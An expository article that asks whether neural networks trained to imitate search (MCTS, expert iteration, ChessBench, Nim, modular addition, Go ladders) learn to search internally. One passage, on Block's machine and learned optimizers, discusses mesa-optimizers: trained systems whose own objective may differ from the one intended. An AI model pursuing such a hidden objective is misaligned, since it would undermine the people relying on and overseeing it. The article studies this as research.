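# Do networks trained to imitate search learn to search internally?

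## How networks are trained on the results of search

An explicit search generates candidate moves, paths or hypotheses, evaluates and compares them, then chooses among them or combines them. A neural network instead passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce an answer, a process called a forward pass. Developers often combine the two by running a slow search on many problems and training a network to return the same answers in a single forward pass. They have used this method to build programs that play chess or Go, find paths through graphs, or propose the next step of a mathematical proof.

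The training method does not settle whether such a network learns to search internally. Each training example pairs a problem with the result of a search and leaves out the positions that the search examined and rejected. When Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, trained networks to play the board game Hex, each search ran 10,000 simulated games from one position, and the part needed for training fit in a vector of well under one kilobyte. Any internal computation that produces the right vector fits the training data equally well.

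### A small game tree

Suppose a player must choose between two moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The resulting positions are scored from −1 (a certain loss for the player) to +1 (a certain win). The replies to A lead to +0.9 and −0.3, and the replies to B lead to +0.3 and +0.2. Minimax search assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player. Working back from the ends of the tree, it takes the lowest score wherever the opponent moves and the highest wherever the player moves. A is therefore worth −0.3 and B is worth +0.2, so the program plays B, even though A has the higher average score (0.30 against 0.25).

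The program can also skip some replies. Once it has calculated that B guarantees +0.2 and that one reply to A is worth −0.3, it doesn't need to examine A's other reply. The strongest chess programs had used this shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, for at least four decades when *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented an alternative. Even with pruning, search trees grow quickly. If every position offered 30 legal moves, there would be 810,000 possible sequences of just four plies (a ply is one move by one player).

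### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds a tree of future positions through repeated simulation. It deals with the growth in the number of possible positions by visiting promising moves more often. Modern versions guide the search with a policy network, which gives each possible move a probability, and a value network, which estimates the outcome. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) presented in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, combines the two in one network with two outputs.

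For every move a in every position s of the tree, the program stores the policy network's probability P(s,a), the number of visits so far N(s,a), and the mean value Q(s,a) of the positions reached through that move. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each simulation into four phases: selection, expansion, evaluation and backup.

In the selection phase the program walks down the tree from the present position, at each step taking the move with the highest sum Q(s,a) + U(s,a). The second term is an exploration bonus:

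U(s,a) = c × P(s,a) × √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

The sum is over all legal moves b, and the constant c sets the amount of exploration. This is the PUCT rule, which *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) traces to work by Rosin in 2011. The bonus is large for a move with a high probability and few visits. It shrinks as the move gets more visits, so in the long run the choice of move depends on the values.

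In the small tree, the policy network gives A a probability of 0.8, because it is the capture, and B 0.2. Suppose that after ten simulations A has eight visits with a mean value of 0.0, B has two visits with a mean of 0.25, and c is 1. The bonus is 0.8 × 3.16 / 9 = 0.28 for A and 0.2 × 3.16 / 3 = 0.21 for B. Adding the mean values gives totals of 0.28 for A and 0.46 for B, so the eleventh simulation goes through B, even though the network gave A the higher probability.

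The walk ends at a position that the program has not yet evaluated. The program expands the tree there by running the network once on the new position, which gives move probabilities and an estimate v of the outcome. It attaches the probabilities to the legal moves and sets their visit counts to zero. Older versions of MCTS estimated the outcome by playing the game out with quick or random moves. In the backup phase, the program returns along the path it took, adds one to each visit count and updates each mean value with v. At the opponent's turns, the selection rule favours moves that are good for the opponent, so most visits below A eventually go through the strong reply, and A's mean value falls towards −0.3.

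Silver, Hubert and colleagues argued that averaging a network's evaluations over a large subtree lets many of their errors cancel, while a strict minimax carries the biggest error up to the root. Their program examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the alpha-beta program it defeated.

When the simulations end, the visit counts at the root are converted into move probabilities. AlphaGo Zero gives each move a probability proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is the move's visit count and τ is a "temperature". At τ = 1, each move's probability equals its share of the visits, and as τ approaches zero, the probability of the most visited move approaches 1. If A ends with 30 visits out of 100 and B with 70, their probabilities at τ = 1 are 0.3 and 0.7. When these shares are used in training, they are called the visit-count target.

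*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) lists four things a finished search can pass on: the chosen move, the distribution over moves at the root, an estimate of the position's value, and the continuations that justify the choice. The visit-count target keeps the distribution over moves but drops the continuations. Grill and colleagues showed that visit shares under PUCT track the solution of a regularized optimization problem, in effect a compromise between favouring high-valued moves and staying close to the policy network's own probabilities (summarised in *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search*, 2026). A's 30 visits therefore partly reflect the network's earlier preference for it.

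### Expert iteration

A network that imitates a search can also improve the next search. Anthony and colleagues turned this into a training method called expert iteration. They compared it to the way human players study, in which slow analysis improves intuition, which then guides later analysis. In their terms, the tree search is the "expert" and the network is the "apprentice".

1. The apprentice plays games against itself, and the program samples positions from them.
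2. The expert searches each of these positions and records a target.
3. Training fits a new apprentice to the targets.
4. The new apprentice guides the search from then on, which makes a stronger expert for the next round.

The choice of training target affects how well the network plays. In Hex on a nine-by-nine board, Anthony and colleagues trained one network on the single move that MCTS chose and another on the share of visits MCTS gave each move, with 100,000 searched positions for each. The two networks failed to predict the search's move about equally often, in 47.0% and 47.7% of positions respectively, but the one trained on visit shares was stronger by 50 ± 13 Elo points (a gap of 200 points means winning about three games in four). Training on visit shares penalises a network only lightly for confusing two nearly equal moves, which leaves more of its capacity for positions where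 the choice matters. After training on three more batches of data, this network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated.

The network also improved the search. MCTS with the network's probabilities added to its selection rule beat plain MCTS in 97% of games. Doubling the number of simulations in plain MCTS gave a win rate of only 56%.

AlphaGo Zero, developed independently, runs the same loop starting from random weights. In a three-day run, it played 4.9 million games against itself, using 1,600 simulations per search. A new network replaced the old one for generating games only after winning more than 55% of 400 test games against it. AlphaZero, the successor that Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied to chess, shogi and Go, drops this test, updates a single network continually and uses 800 simulations per search.

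Training one system, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, is also called distillation. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program modeled on AlphaZero, is an unusual case. One of its developers, writing as Cyanogenoid in *Understanding Training against Q as Knowledge Distillation*, pointed out that when the value output is trained on the search's averages, the teacher is the student evaluated 800 times.

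### The policy loss

The loss is the number that training reduces. For a position with move probabilities p and value estimate v from the network, visit-count target π, and final game result z, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero both use

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The first term penalises errors in predicting the outcome. The middle term is the policy loss, the cross-entropy between the search's distribution and the network's. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small.

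For moves A and B, the network started with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the search returned 0.3 and 0.7. With natural logarithms, the policy loss before training is −(0.3 × ln 0.8 + 0.7 × ln 0.2) = 1.19. The loss is lowest when the network also gives 0.3 and 0.7, where it is −(0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.7 × ln 0.7) = 0.61. Training can therefore reduce the loss by at most 0.58. The loss cannot reach zero because the target is spread over two moves.

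The correction passed back to the network is smaller still. A policy network computes a raw score for each move and converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the policy loss with respect to each score is p(a) − π(a), here +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so gradient descent lowers A's score and raises B's. Those two numbers do not encode the reply that refutes A. The network may learn to represent that reply, or it may just as well learn to respond to some visible feature of positions in which such captures tend to fail.

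### Heuristics, lookahead and internal search

A heuristic is a rule that maps features of the present input to an answer without working through alternatives. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, give the example of a knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once, which a network could learn to play purely from the geometry of the pieces. (In older chess programs the word usually means a hand-written rule that steers an explicit search. Here the rule comes from training and may do the whole job.)

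Lookahead means that the network represents future states or moves and uses them causally to choose its present output. For example, a network looks ahead if its middle layers represent the opponent's strong reply to move A and this representation lowers the probability of A. Lookahead requires only one line of play, so a network could look ahead by following a single forced sequence to checkmate and playing its first move, without ever representing an alternative.

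Internal search also requires the network to consider several alternatives, evaluate them, and select or combine them by comparison. In the example, it would have to represent what follows A and what follows B, then compare them to choose the move. Jenner and colleagues tested for lookahead along one line but left open whether the network compares lines, which they would count as search. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes the planning horizon from "branch awareness", the ability to keep several plausible futures available before committing to one.

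There are arguments both for and against expecting these networks to learn to search internally. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) observed that training can either produce a set of highly tuned heuristics for finding good actions or produce a system that searches for them as it runs. They thought chess and Go favoured search at run time, because the positions branch into too many new cases for prepared rules to cover. They suggested that a network that played chess well without an external search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. But they also expected pressure on running time to favour heuristics worked out in advance, and a forward pass with a fixed number of layers puts a hard limit on running time.

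### Behaviour, probes and interventions

Behavioural evidence is the easiest to gather: researchers measure how well a network plays, whether it copes with problems unlike its training data, and whether extra computation helps. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a test on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, in which a network solved more levels when it had extra computing steps before its first move. Such results make planning more plausible, but a network with many heuristics might also play well. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a chess network in which learned preferences can override lookahead, so a wrong move does not prove that lookahead is missing.

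A probe is a small classifier trained to read specific information, such as the player's move after next, from the network's internal activations. If it succeeds on positions outside its training set, the activations contain that information in some form. However, the probe may have computed the answer itself from a description of the board. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained the same probe on a copy of their network with random weights, where a high score could come only from the probe's own computation. Even if the control rules this out, the network may not use the information, because a future move can be readable from activations that don't affect the current move.

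Causal interventions test whether a network uses a representation when it chooses a move. In activation patching, researchers run the network on a "clean" position and on a "corrupted" one that differs in a small detail, such as an added pawn. They then rerun the clean position, replacing the activation at one place with the one from the corrupted run. If the probability of the right move drops sharply, that place held information the network needed. The usual measure is the change in log odds; a fall of 2 takes a move from 50% to 12%. The result depends heavily on which corruption researchers choose. Jenner and colleagues picked changes that altered a strong network's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network, to isolate what the strong one does beyond simple pattern matching. Other interventions set an activation to zero or give it a new value. Taufeeque and colleagues altered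 activations that represent a direction of movement and checked whether the Sokoban agent then moved in that direction. Such an effect establishes that a representation of the future guides the choice. To establish internal search, researchers would also have to find the alternatives and the point at which the network compares them.

### Posteriors and amortized inference

The same question arises where the slow procedure computes a probability distribution instead of a move. In Bayesian reasoning a prior gives each hypothesis h a probability before the data x arrive, and the posterior is the distribution after the update:

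p(h | x) = p(x | h) p(h) / Σ p(x | h′) p(h′)

Suppose a coin is either fair or biased to land heads 80% of the time, with even prior odds, and it lands heads three times in a row. A fair coin does this with probability 0.125 and the biased coin with probability 0.512, so the posterior probability of bias is 0.512 / 0.637 = 0.80. The denominator has one term for each hypothesis, so with 50 unknown yes-or-no facts it has about 10^15 terms. With continuous unknowns it becomes an integral that often has no closed form. Statisticians then use samplers such as Markov chain Monte Carlo, which move through the space of hypotheses and visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Each new dataset may require a long run.

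Amortized inference shifts computation from each new dataset to an initial training phase. Developers train a network once, on many datasets, so that it returns an approximate posterior for a new dataset in a single forward pass. The training data can consist of simulated pairs of hypotheses and data or of answers from a slow sampler. The network resembles a policy network for a board game, except that it takes a dataset instead of a board position and outputs a distribution over hypotheses instead of moves. It would be searching internally if it generated candidate hypotheses, evaluated them against the data and combined them.

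A network can give exactly the right posterior without comparing hypotheses. In the coin problem, the log odds that the coin is biased equal 0.47 times the number of heads minus 0.92 times the number of tails. A network that counts heads and tails and takes this weighted sum gives the correct posterior for every sequence of tosses, but it never represents the two coins separately or compares them.

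## Why matching a search's answers does not reveal a network's method

A network's answers to the coin problem do not show whether it counted heads and tails or compared the two coins. Similarly, matching a search's moves in a game does not show that a network searches, because a search defines a function from positions to moves, and very different algorithms can compute the same function.

### Three ways to win at Nim

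In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the first player has 12 legal moves. The only winning move is to reduce the heap of 3 to 1.

A full minimax search finds this move by working back from the empty board. Play can reach 120 positions (4 × 5 × 6, counting the start and the empty board), and in 18 of them the player to move loses against perfect play. If the first player removes the whole heap of 3, for example, the opponent can win by reducing the 5 to 4 and then copying each of the first player's moves in the other heap. The search therefore rejects that move, along with ten others. It keeps the move that leaves 1, 4 and 5, because the first player has a winning answer to each of the opponent's ten replies.

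A much shorter method has been known since 1901. The player writes each heap in binary and counts the ones in each column:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The player to move is losing exactly when every column contains an even number of 1s. Here only the twos column has an odd number. Its only 1 is in the heap of 3, and changing that digit to 0 turns 011 into 001, a heap of 1. Changing the same digit in the heap of 4 or 5 would mean adding counters. Adding binary numbers without carrying is called XOR, and the XOR of all the heaps (here 010, or 2) is called the nim-sum.

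A player could also memorise a table with a winning move for each of the 102 positions that have one. A student network trained on the search's answers could learn the table, the XOR rule or the search, and its moves would be equally good in each case. Only the search generates alternatives and compares them. The XOR rule never fails, but it is a heuristic because it uses only features of the current position.

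### Methods that agree only on the training data

So far we have assumed that the student has seen the right answer for every position. Real training sets cover only a small part of the possible inputs, so they don't fully determine the function either. Two methods that agree on every training example can give different answers on other inputs.

In *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, Riis (2024) trained small networks on correct moves for Nim with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters. For each of a million examples, a program took a board with a nim-sum of zero, made a random move, and recorded all the winning replies. One network received only the resulting board and chose a winning reply on about 8% of new examples. A second network also received the board from before the random move and chose a winning reply on 99.998% of new examples.

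The second network could use a shortcut. Because the earlier board always has a nim-sum of zero, the nim-sum of the present board equals the XOR of the changed heap's old and new sizes. The network only has to find the heap that changed and cancel the change's effect on the nim-sum, without combining all 20 heaps.

The smaller game shows that this shortcut can fail when the nim-sum before the opponent's move was not zero. From 3, 4, 5, the winning move is to reduce 3 to 1, whatever the previous position was. If the opponent moved from 3, 4, 7, the earlier nim-sum was zero. The XOR of 7 and 5 is 2, and cancelling it means reducing 3 to 1, which wins. If the opponent moved from 3, 4, 6, the earlier nim-sum was not zero. The XOR of 6 and 5 is 3, and cancelling it means removing the heap of 3, which loses.

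Riis generated the test examples in the same way as the training examples, so the 99.998% score is consistent with both the shortcut and the full XOR rule. The shortcut seems more likely, since a network with the same two hidden layers learned almost nothing from the current board alone.

### Nim learned by self-play

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained networks to play Nim by expert iteration in the style of AlphaZero. The boards had five heaps, starting with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, or six or seven heaps. The networks were recurrent, so they read the board one symbol at a time and could in principle keep a running XOR. With five heaps, the value network learned to tell won positions from lost ones 90% of the time. Its accuracy fell to just over 60% with six heaps and to about 50%, no better than guessing, with seven. The policy network's moves on seven heaps were also nearly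 indistinguishable from random ones. Yet the training losses had fallen, and for much of the run the program had been getting stronger against its own earlier versions.

Two control experiments suggest that the parity rule is the obstacle. In the first, Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with lookup tables and ran the same training on five heaps. The policy table reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice the policy network's, so the training loop could produce good moves on that board. In the second, they gave each player separate heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, which requires no parity calculation, and the network learned it within ten rounds of self-play.

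The five-heap network's good move in the opening position was also misleading. It gave 97.9% probability to the winning move there, but when the fourth heap had two fewer counters, it gave 97.4% to a losing move. More than four million search simulations guided by the network failed to find the only winning move in that second position. Zhou and Riis call a player a "champion" if it wins from the normal starting position and an "expert" if it finds the best move in any legal position. The network's mistake shows that it was not an expert, although it was close to a champion on this board.

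Leela Chess Zero showed a milder case of the same weakness. In a chess position built to imitate a small Nim variant, its policy network assigned a probability of 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. A few steps of explicit search corrected the choice.

These failures occur in networks that are trained by self-play and choose a move in a single pass. Language models that write out their reasoning play Nim almost perfectly, according to *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026). GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 played one disguised version of the game near-optimally, even though they identified it as Nim in only 75.7% and 71.3% of their reasoning texts, respectively. Writing gives a model as many steps as it needs to combine the heaps one by one.

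### Clocks and pizzas

Networks can also learn different methods from the same training data and reach perfect accuracy with each. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. Adding hours on a clock face works the same way, with 12 in place of 59.

Some of the networks used a method that earlier researchers had discovered, which Zhong and colleagues call the "clock". They represented each number as a point on a circle and added the angles. For example, on a 12-hour clock face, adding three hours to 10 o'clock means adding 90° to 300°. The total is 390°, a full turn plus 30°, which is 1 o'clock.

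Other networks used a previously undescribed method, the "pizza". It starts from the same circle but averages the two points to get their midpoint. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. On the 12-hour face, for example, the midpoints of 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 12 and 1 all lie on the line that passes halfway between 12 and 1. The network can therefore find the sum by working out which "slice" the midpoint falls in.

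The two methods score a candidate answer c differently. For inputs a and b, and a constant w that sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle, the scores are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The clock and pizza scores are both highest at the correct sum. The extra factor in the pizza score shrinks as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint then falls near the centre, where all the slices meet. Networks compensated by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. When Zhong and colleagues left one pizza network with a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

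In "The Clock and the Pizza", every network in the main comparison correctly answered all the sums held out from training, so the answers alone could not show which networks used the clock method and which used the pizza method. The scores that the networks gave to each possible answer could distinguish the two. In one network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in these scores, while the clock formula accounted for 75%. About two thirds of the one-layer networks trained for the paper did not arrange the numbers in a clean circle.

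*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both methods as versions of one abstract algorithm. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the correct sum is the candidate common to all the groups. Whether two networks share a method therefore depends on how detailed a description of their methods is used. For internal search, the relevant detail is whether a network represents alternatives and compares them.

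### Arithmetic by many heuristics

A learned method need not be a single algorithm. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps. In Llama3-8B, it traced the answers to about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, around 1.5% of the layer's neurons. Most of these responded to a simple pattern. For example, one neuron was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. If a second neuron favoured answers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would be favoured by both. The model reaches the right answer by combining many such weak preferences.

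Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by sorting 91% of the important neurons into types of heuristic, then disabling the neurons of one type at a time. On prompts where the disabled heuristic should apply, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. It fell less on other prompts. Some accuracy would be expected to remain if several unrelated heuristics support each answer. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

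The result is neither a table of memorised sums nor the column-by-column method that children learn. But the researchers chose the categories of heuristic themselves, and the models they studied read a number like 226 as a single symbol. Models that read one digit at a time might learn something closer to the column method.

### What selects a method and what can identify it

Zhong and colleagues could switch their networks between the two methods by changing the architecture. The clock method requires multiplying the two inputs. A transformer can do this with attention, which combines information from different positions. As the researchers weakened attention, the networks switched to the pizza method at a fairly sharp boundary. Wider networks needed stronger attention to keep using the clock method.

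A network's depth limits which methods it can use. Riis proved that a restricted type of network with a fixed number of layers cannot play perfect Nim on boards of every size, because it cannot compute whether a large collection of digits contains an odd or even number of 1s. The proof assumes that the network's weights and thresholds stay within a fixed range as the board grows, which need not be true of ordinary networks. A recurrent network avoids this limit by updating a running XOR after each heap, but the number of steps then grows with the number of heaps.

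A network may also fail to learn a method that it could represent, as the recurrent networks of Zhou and Riis did. The training data also matter. In Riis's experiment, adding one board to the input made a much easier rule available, but the network still took time to learn it. Partway through training, the two-board network made 46,206 errors on 100,000 test positions, and in all but two of those errors, its proposed change was wrong only in the last binary digit.

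Researchers can tell candidate methods apart by testing the network on inputs where the methods give different answers. The move from 3, 4, 6 to 3, 4, 5 would distinguish the cancelling shortcut from the full XOR rule. Larger problems also help, because adding a heap multiplies the size of a table but adds only one step to the XOR calculation. When methods give the same answer on every input, as the clock and the pizza do, researchers have to examine the scores or intervene on the network's activations.

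Interventions may still leave several explanations possible. In the experiments of *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), more than one part of a network could reproduce the same behaviour, and several different algorithms passed causal tests of whether their steps matched the network's internal states. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) note that mechanistic interpretability has no precise definition of a valid interpretation. They propose testing whether two networks share an interpretation without first stating what it is. Finding that activations behave like a search is therefore stronger evidence when the experiment also rules out a specific rival explanation.

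### Block's machine and learned optimizers

Philosophers discussed this problem before it became a practical one for neural networks. In 1981 Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation that would fit into an hour. After each sentence a person types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the conversation so far and prints the next line. It could converse as well as a person, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers had worked out every reply in advance. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, disputes this and argues that the machine's lack of intelligence lies in its linguistic behaviour.

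Block's second example is closer to a student network. A man named Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and repeats each one's moves against the other. His games look brilliant, but the grandmasters thought of the moves.

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap is not an optimizer because it does not search, although its designer searched for a shape that would hold water in. When a trained network is an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer and the training algorithm the base optimizer.

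A network that played Nim by running a minimax search and scoring the final positions as wins or losses would be a mesa-optimizer, but one that uses the XOR rule is not, however well it plays. The difference matters for safety because a mesa-optimizer has its own objective, and correct answers in training do not guarantee that this objective is the intended one. Mesa-optimization is somewhat narrower than internal search, since a network might compare several lines of play using scattered rules of thumb, without a single identifiable objective.

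### When strong performance points to search

Someone who expects networks to search could accept all this and still argue that storing every answer is infeasible. Block's machine would need about 10^1500 stored conversations by his own estimate, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replied that his argument is about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only has to be logically possible. That reply doesn't apply to a real network, which has to fit its method into a limited number of weights.

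A network's performance can show that it has not simply memorised the answers. Riis's two-board network for 20-heap Nim, a game with about 10^24 possible boards, made two errors on 100,000 new examples at its best checkpoint. It had fewer than 200,000 weights, so it could not have memorised the boards. But its two hidden layers could not have searched the game tree either. Ruling out memorisation therefore does not show that a network searches, because it could be using compact rules or a collection of heuristics.

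Making the problem harder does not necessarily make search a better explanation for a network's success. Riis mentions games such as Geography, for which no efficient algorithm can solve every position if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true. A network of modest size could neither store all the answers nor complete an exponentially long search in one forward pass. If it played well, the more likely explanation would be that the test positions were easier than the worst cases.

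Matching a search's answers is the strongest evidence of internal search when a short search is enough to find the answer and the network has enough layers to carry it out. The test positions must also be ones where simpler rules fail, and they should come from a different source than the training data. Even then, the argument relies on ruling out other methods, and researchers may not have considered every alternative. Nobody had considered the pizza method before 2023, for example. Researchers have therefore looked for search inside networks directly, and they have found lookahead in Leela Chess Zero and path-tracing circuits in small transformers.

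## Chess and Go: how much strength remains when the search is removed

Researchers can measure how much search contributes to a game program's strength by switching it off and letting the network choose every move alone. They express the loss in Elo points. The rating formula predicts that a player rated d Elo points above its opponent will score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points in a match, which is 64% for a lead of 100 Elo and 91% for a lead of 400.

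### ChessBench

In 2024, a team at Google DeepMind tried to compress the search of Stockfish 16 into a single network. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million games from the chess website Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. The resulting dataset, ChessBench, has 15.3 billion evaluations. One copy of Stockfish would have needed about 24 years to produce them. The team then trained transformers with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters, and compared three training targets:

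- **Action value:** the network receives a position and a legal move, and predicts Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after that move.
- **State value:** the network receives only a position, and predicts the chance of winning for the player whose turn it is.
- **Best move:** the network receives a position and predicts which move Stockfish rated highest.

Only the best-move player chooses a move in a single forward pass. The action-value player runs the network once for every legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and ordinary code then picks the move with the highest prediction. The state-value player makes each legal move on the board, runs the network on the resulting position, and picks the move that leads to the worst position for the opponent. Both therefore compare the legal moves outside the network, one ply deep. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe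 and Chalmers, 2024) describes choosing moves by value as emulating a search of depth 1. The main ChessBench results come from action-value players, so they are not entirely "searchless".

This enumeration may account for some of their strength. When Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks on 40 million examples of each kind, the action-value and state-value players finished 252 and 264 points above the best-move player. They suspected that the gap arose because the best-move target discards what Stockfish calculated about the other moves. But the best-move player also ran its network only once to choose each move, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

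### The tournament

Ruoss and colleagues played their networks against Stockfish, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, with 400 games for each pair of players. They also tested every player on 10,000 chess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move was correct.

| Player | Search outside the network | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270M transformer | One ply | 2299 | 95.4% |
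| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | Alpha-beta | 2711 | 99.8% |
| AlphaZero, policy network | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | One ply | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | MCTS | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network | One ply | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | MCTS | 2858 | 99.6% |

The largest transformer was rated 412 Elo points below its teacher, which corresponds to an expected score of about 9% against it. AlphaZero lost 693 points when it played from its policy network alone, and Leela lost 566. Evaluating every legal move one ply ahead recovered 215 of those points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela.

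The transformer cannot have memorised its answers to the puzzles, since only 1.33% of the starting positions were in its training data. However, the 9M model was rated 2054 against other programs on Lichess, but only 1539 at Fischer random chess, which shuffles the back-rank pieces before the game. A search can start from any arrangement, although its evaluations may be less accurate in unusual ones. The 515-point drop suggests that much of the small model's skill was tied to patterns from ordinary games.

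### Two ratings for one network

The 270M model also reached a rating of 2895 in blitz games against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. This rating is not on the same scale as the tournament ratings, which the team set using the model's rating of 2299 against other programs on Lichess. Comparing 2895 with Stockfish's tournament rating of 2711 would wrongly suggest that the model is stronger than Stockfish, its teacher, which beat it.

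Elo ratings are only comparable among players who regularly meet, directly or through common opponents, and most people on Lichess rarely play programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest two further reasons for the gap between the network's ratings against people and against programs. People resign lost positions that the network might have failed to win, and programs punish tactical mistakes more reliably. Strong human players who reviewed the games found that in most of its losses to programs, the network lost because of a single tactical blunder. In one game it captured a pawn with its bishop and lost a piece to a simple pawn advance.

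The network also had help from Stockfish in overwhelmingly winning positions, where the network sometimes switched between winning plans without completing any of them. When the network's top five moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99%, the team let Stockfish choose among them.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for searchless networks because nobody has tested them at the slow time controls of serious tournaments. Outside online blitz, the only result they found against a person was a five-game exhibition. Leela's policy network won every game against a player rated above 2100, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

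### AlphaGo Zero and the price of search in Hex

Search made a much bigger difference to AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017. After 40 days of training, the network was rated 3055 on its own and 5185 with five seconds of search per move. Silver and colleagues gave a rating of 3144 on the same scale to AlphaGo Fan, which searched on 176 graphics processors when it beat the European champion in 2015. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, but 2,130 points weaker than the search it had been trained to imitate.

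More training can make up for less search. Jones (2021) measured this trade-off in Hex in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from three-by-three to nine-by-nine and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. He tested some of these on the largest board with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes. For a given playing strength, using ten times as much computation in training cut the computation needed during play by a factor of about 15. The trade-off held down to a tree with a single node, which amounts to running the network once.

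Jones was surprised at first, because play seemed to need much less computation than training. His explanation was that a search only has to improve the move in one position, while training has to improve the network's moves across all the positions it might meet. However, a developer trains the network once but has to run the search at every move.

The result may not carry over to larger games. Nine-by-nine Hex is small enough for a program to play perfectly, and Jones's best agents matched such a program. The computation needed to reach perfect play grew sevenfold with each step in board size. If that trend continued, training for a 13-by-13 board would take about 2,400 times as much computation. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that later researchers found a similar relation between training computation and strength in Connect Four and Pentago, but that does not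 show that training and search trade off at the same rate in those games.

### Ladders in Go

Average ratings reveal little about how far ahead a network can calculate. A more specific test is the ladder, a capturing sequence in Go. Each move by the attacker leaves a group of stones one move from capture, and the defender escapes for the moment by adding a stone to the group. The sequence zigzags diagonally to the edge of the board, where the defender loses the whole group. If one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already stands in the path, the group can connect to it and escape.

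A ladder in Go can last for dozens of plies, but the players have hardly any choice of moves, so even a simple search can follow it to the end. AlphaGo Zero mastered ladders only late in its training, although human beginners learn them early.

Du (2023), in *Inside the Mind of a Superhuman Go Model*, studied ladders in Leela Zero, an open-source replication of AlphaGo Zero (and a different program from Leela Chess Zero). In each of 50 pairs of positions, one board had a breaker (a stone in the ladder's path that lets the chased stones escape) and the other did not. Without search, the network gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of 39.7% when there was no breaker and 3.4% when there was one. A single forward pass therefore took account of a stone that would matter only several moves later.

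The network need not have played out those moves internally. Du used activation patching, copying activations from the board with a breaker into the run on the board without one. Copying one of the 256 channels in the first five layers produced 79.9% of the breaker's effect on the log probability of the ladder move. Information can travel only two points across the board per layer, and the signal appeared about as early as this limit allows. It barely changed when Du moved a stone so that there was no ladder. The channel therefore seems to detect stones along a diagonal, whether or not a ladder is heading towards them.

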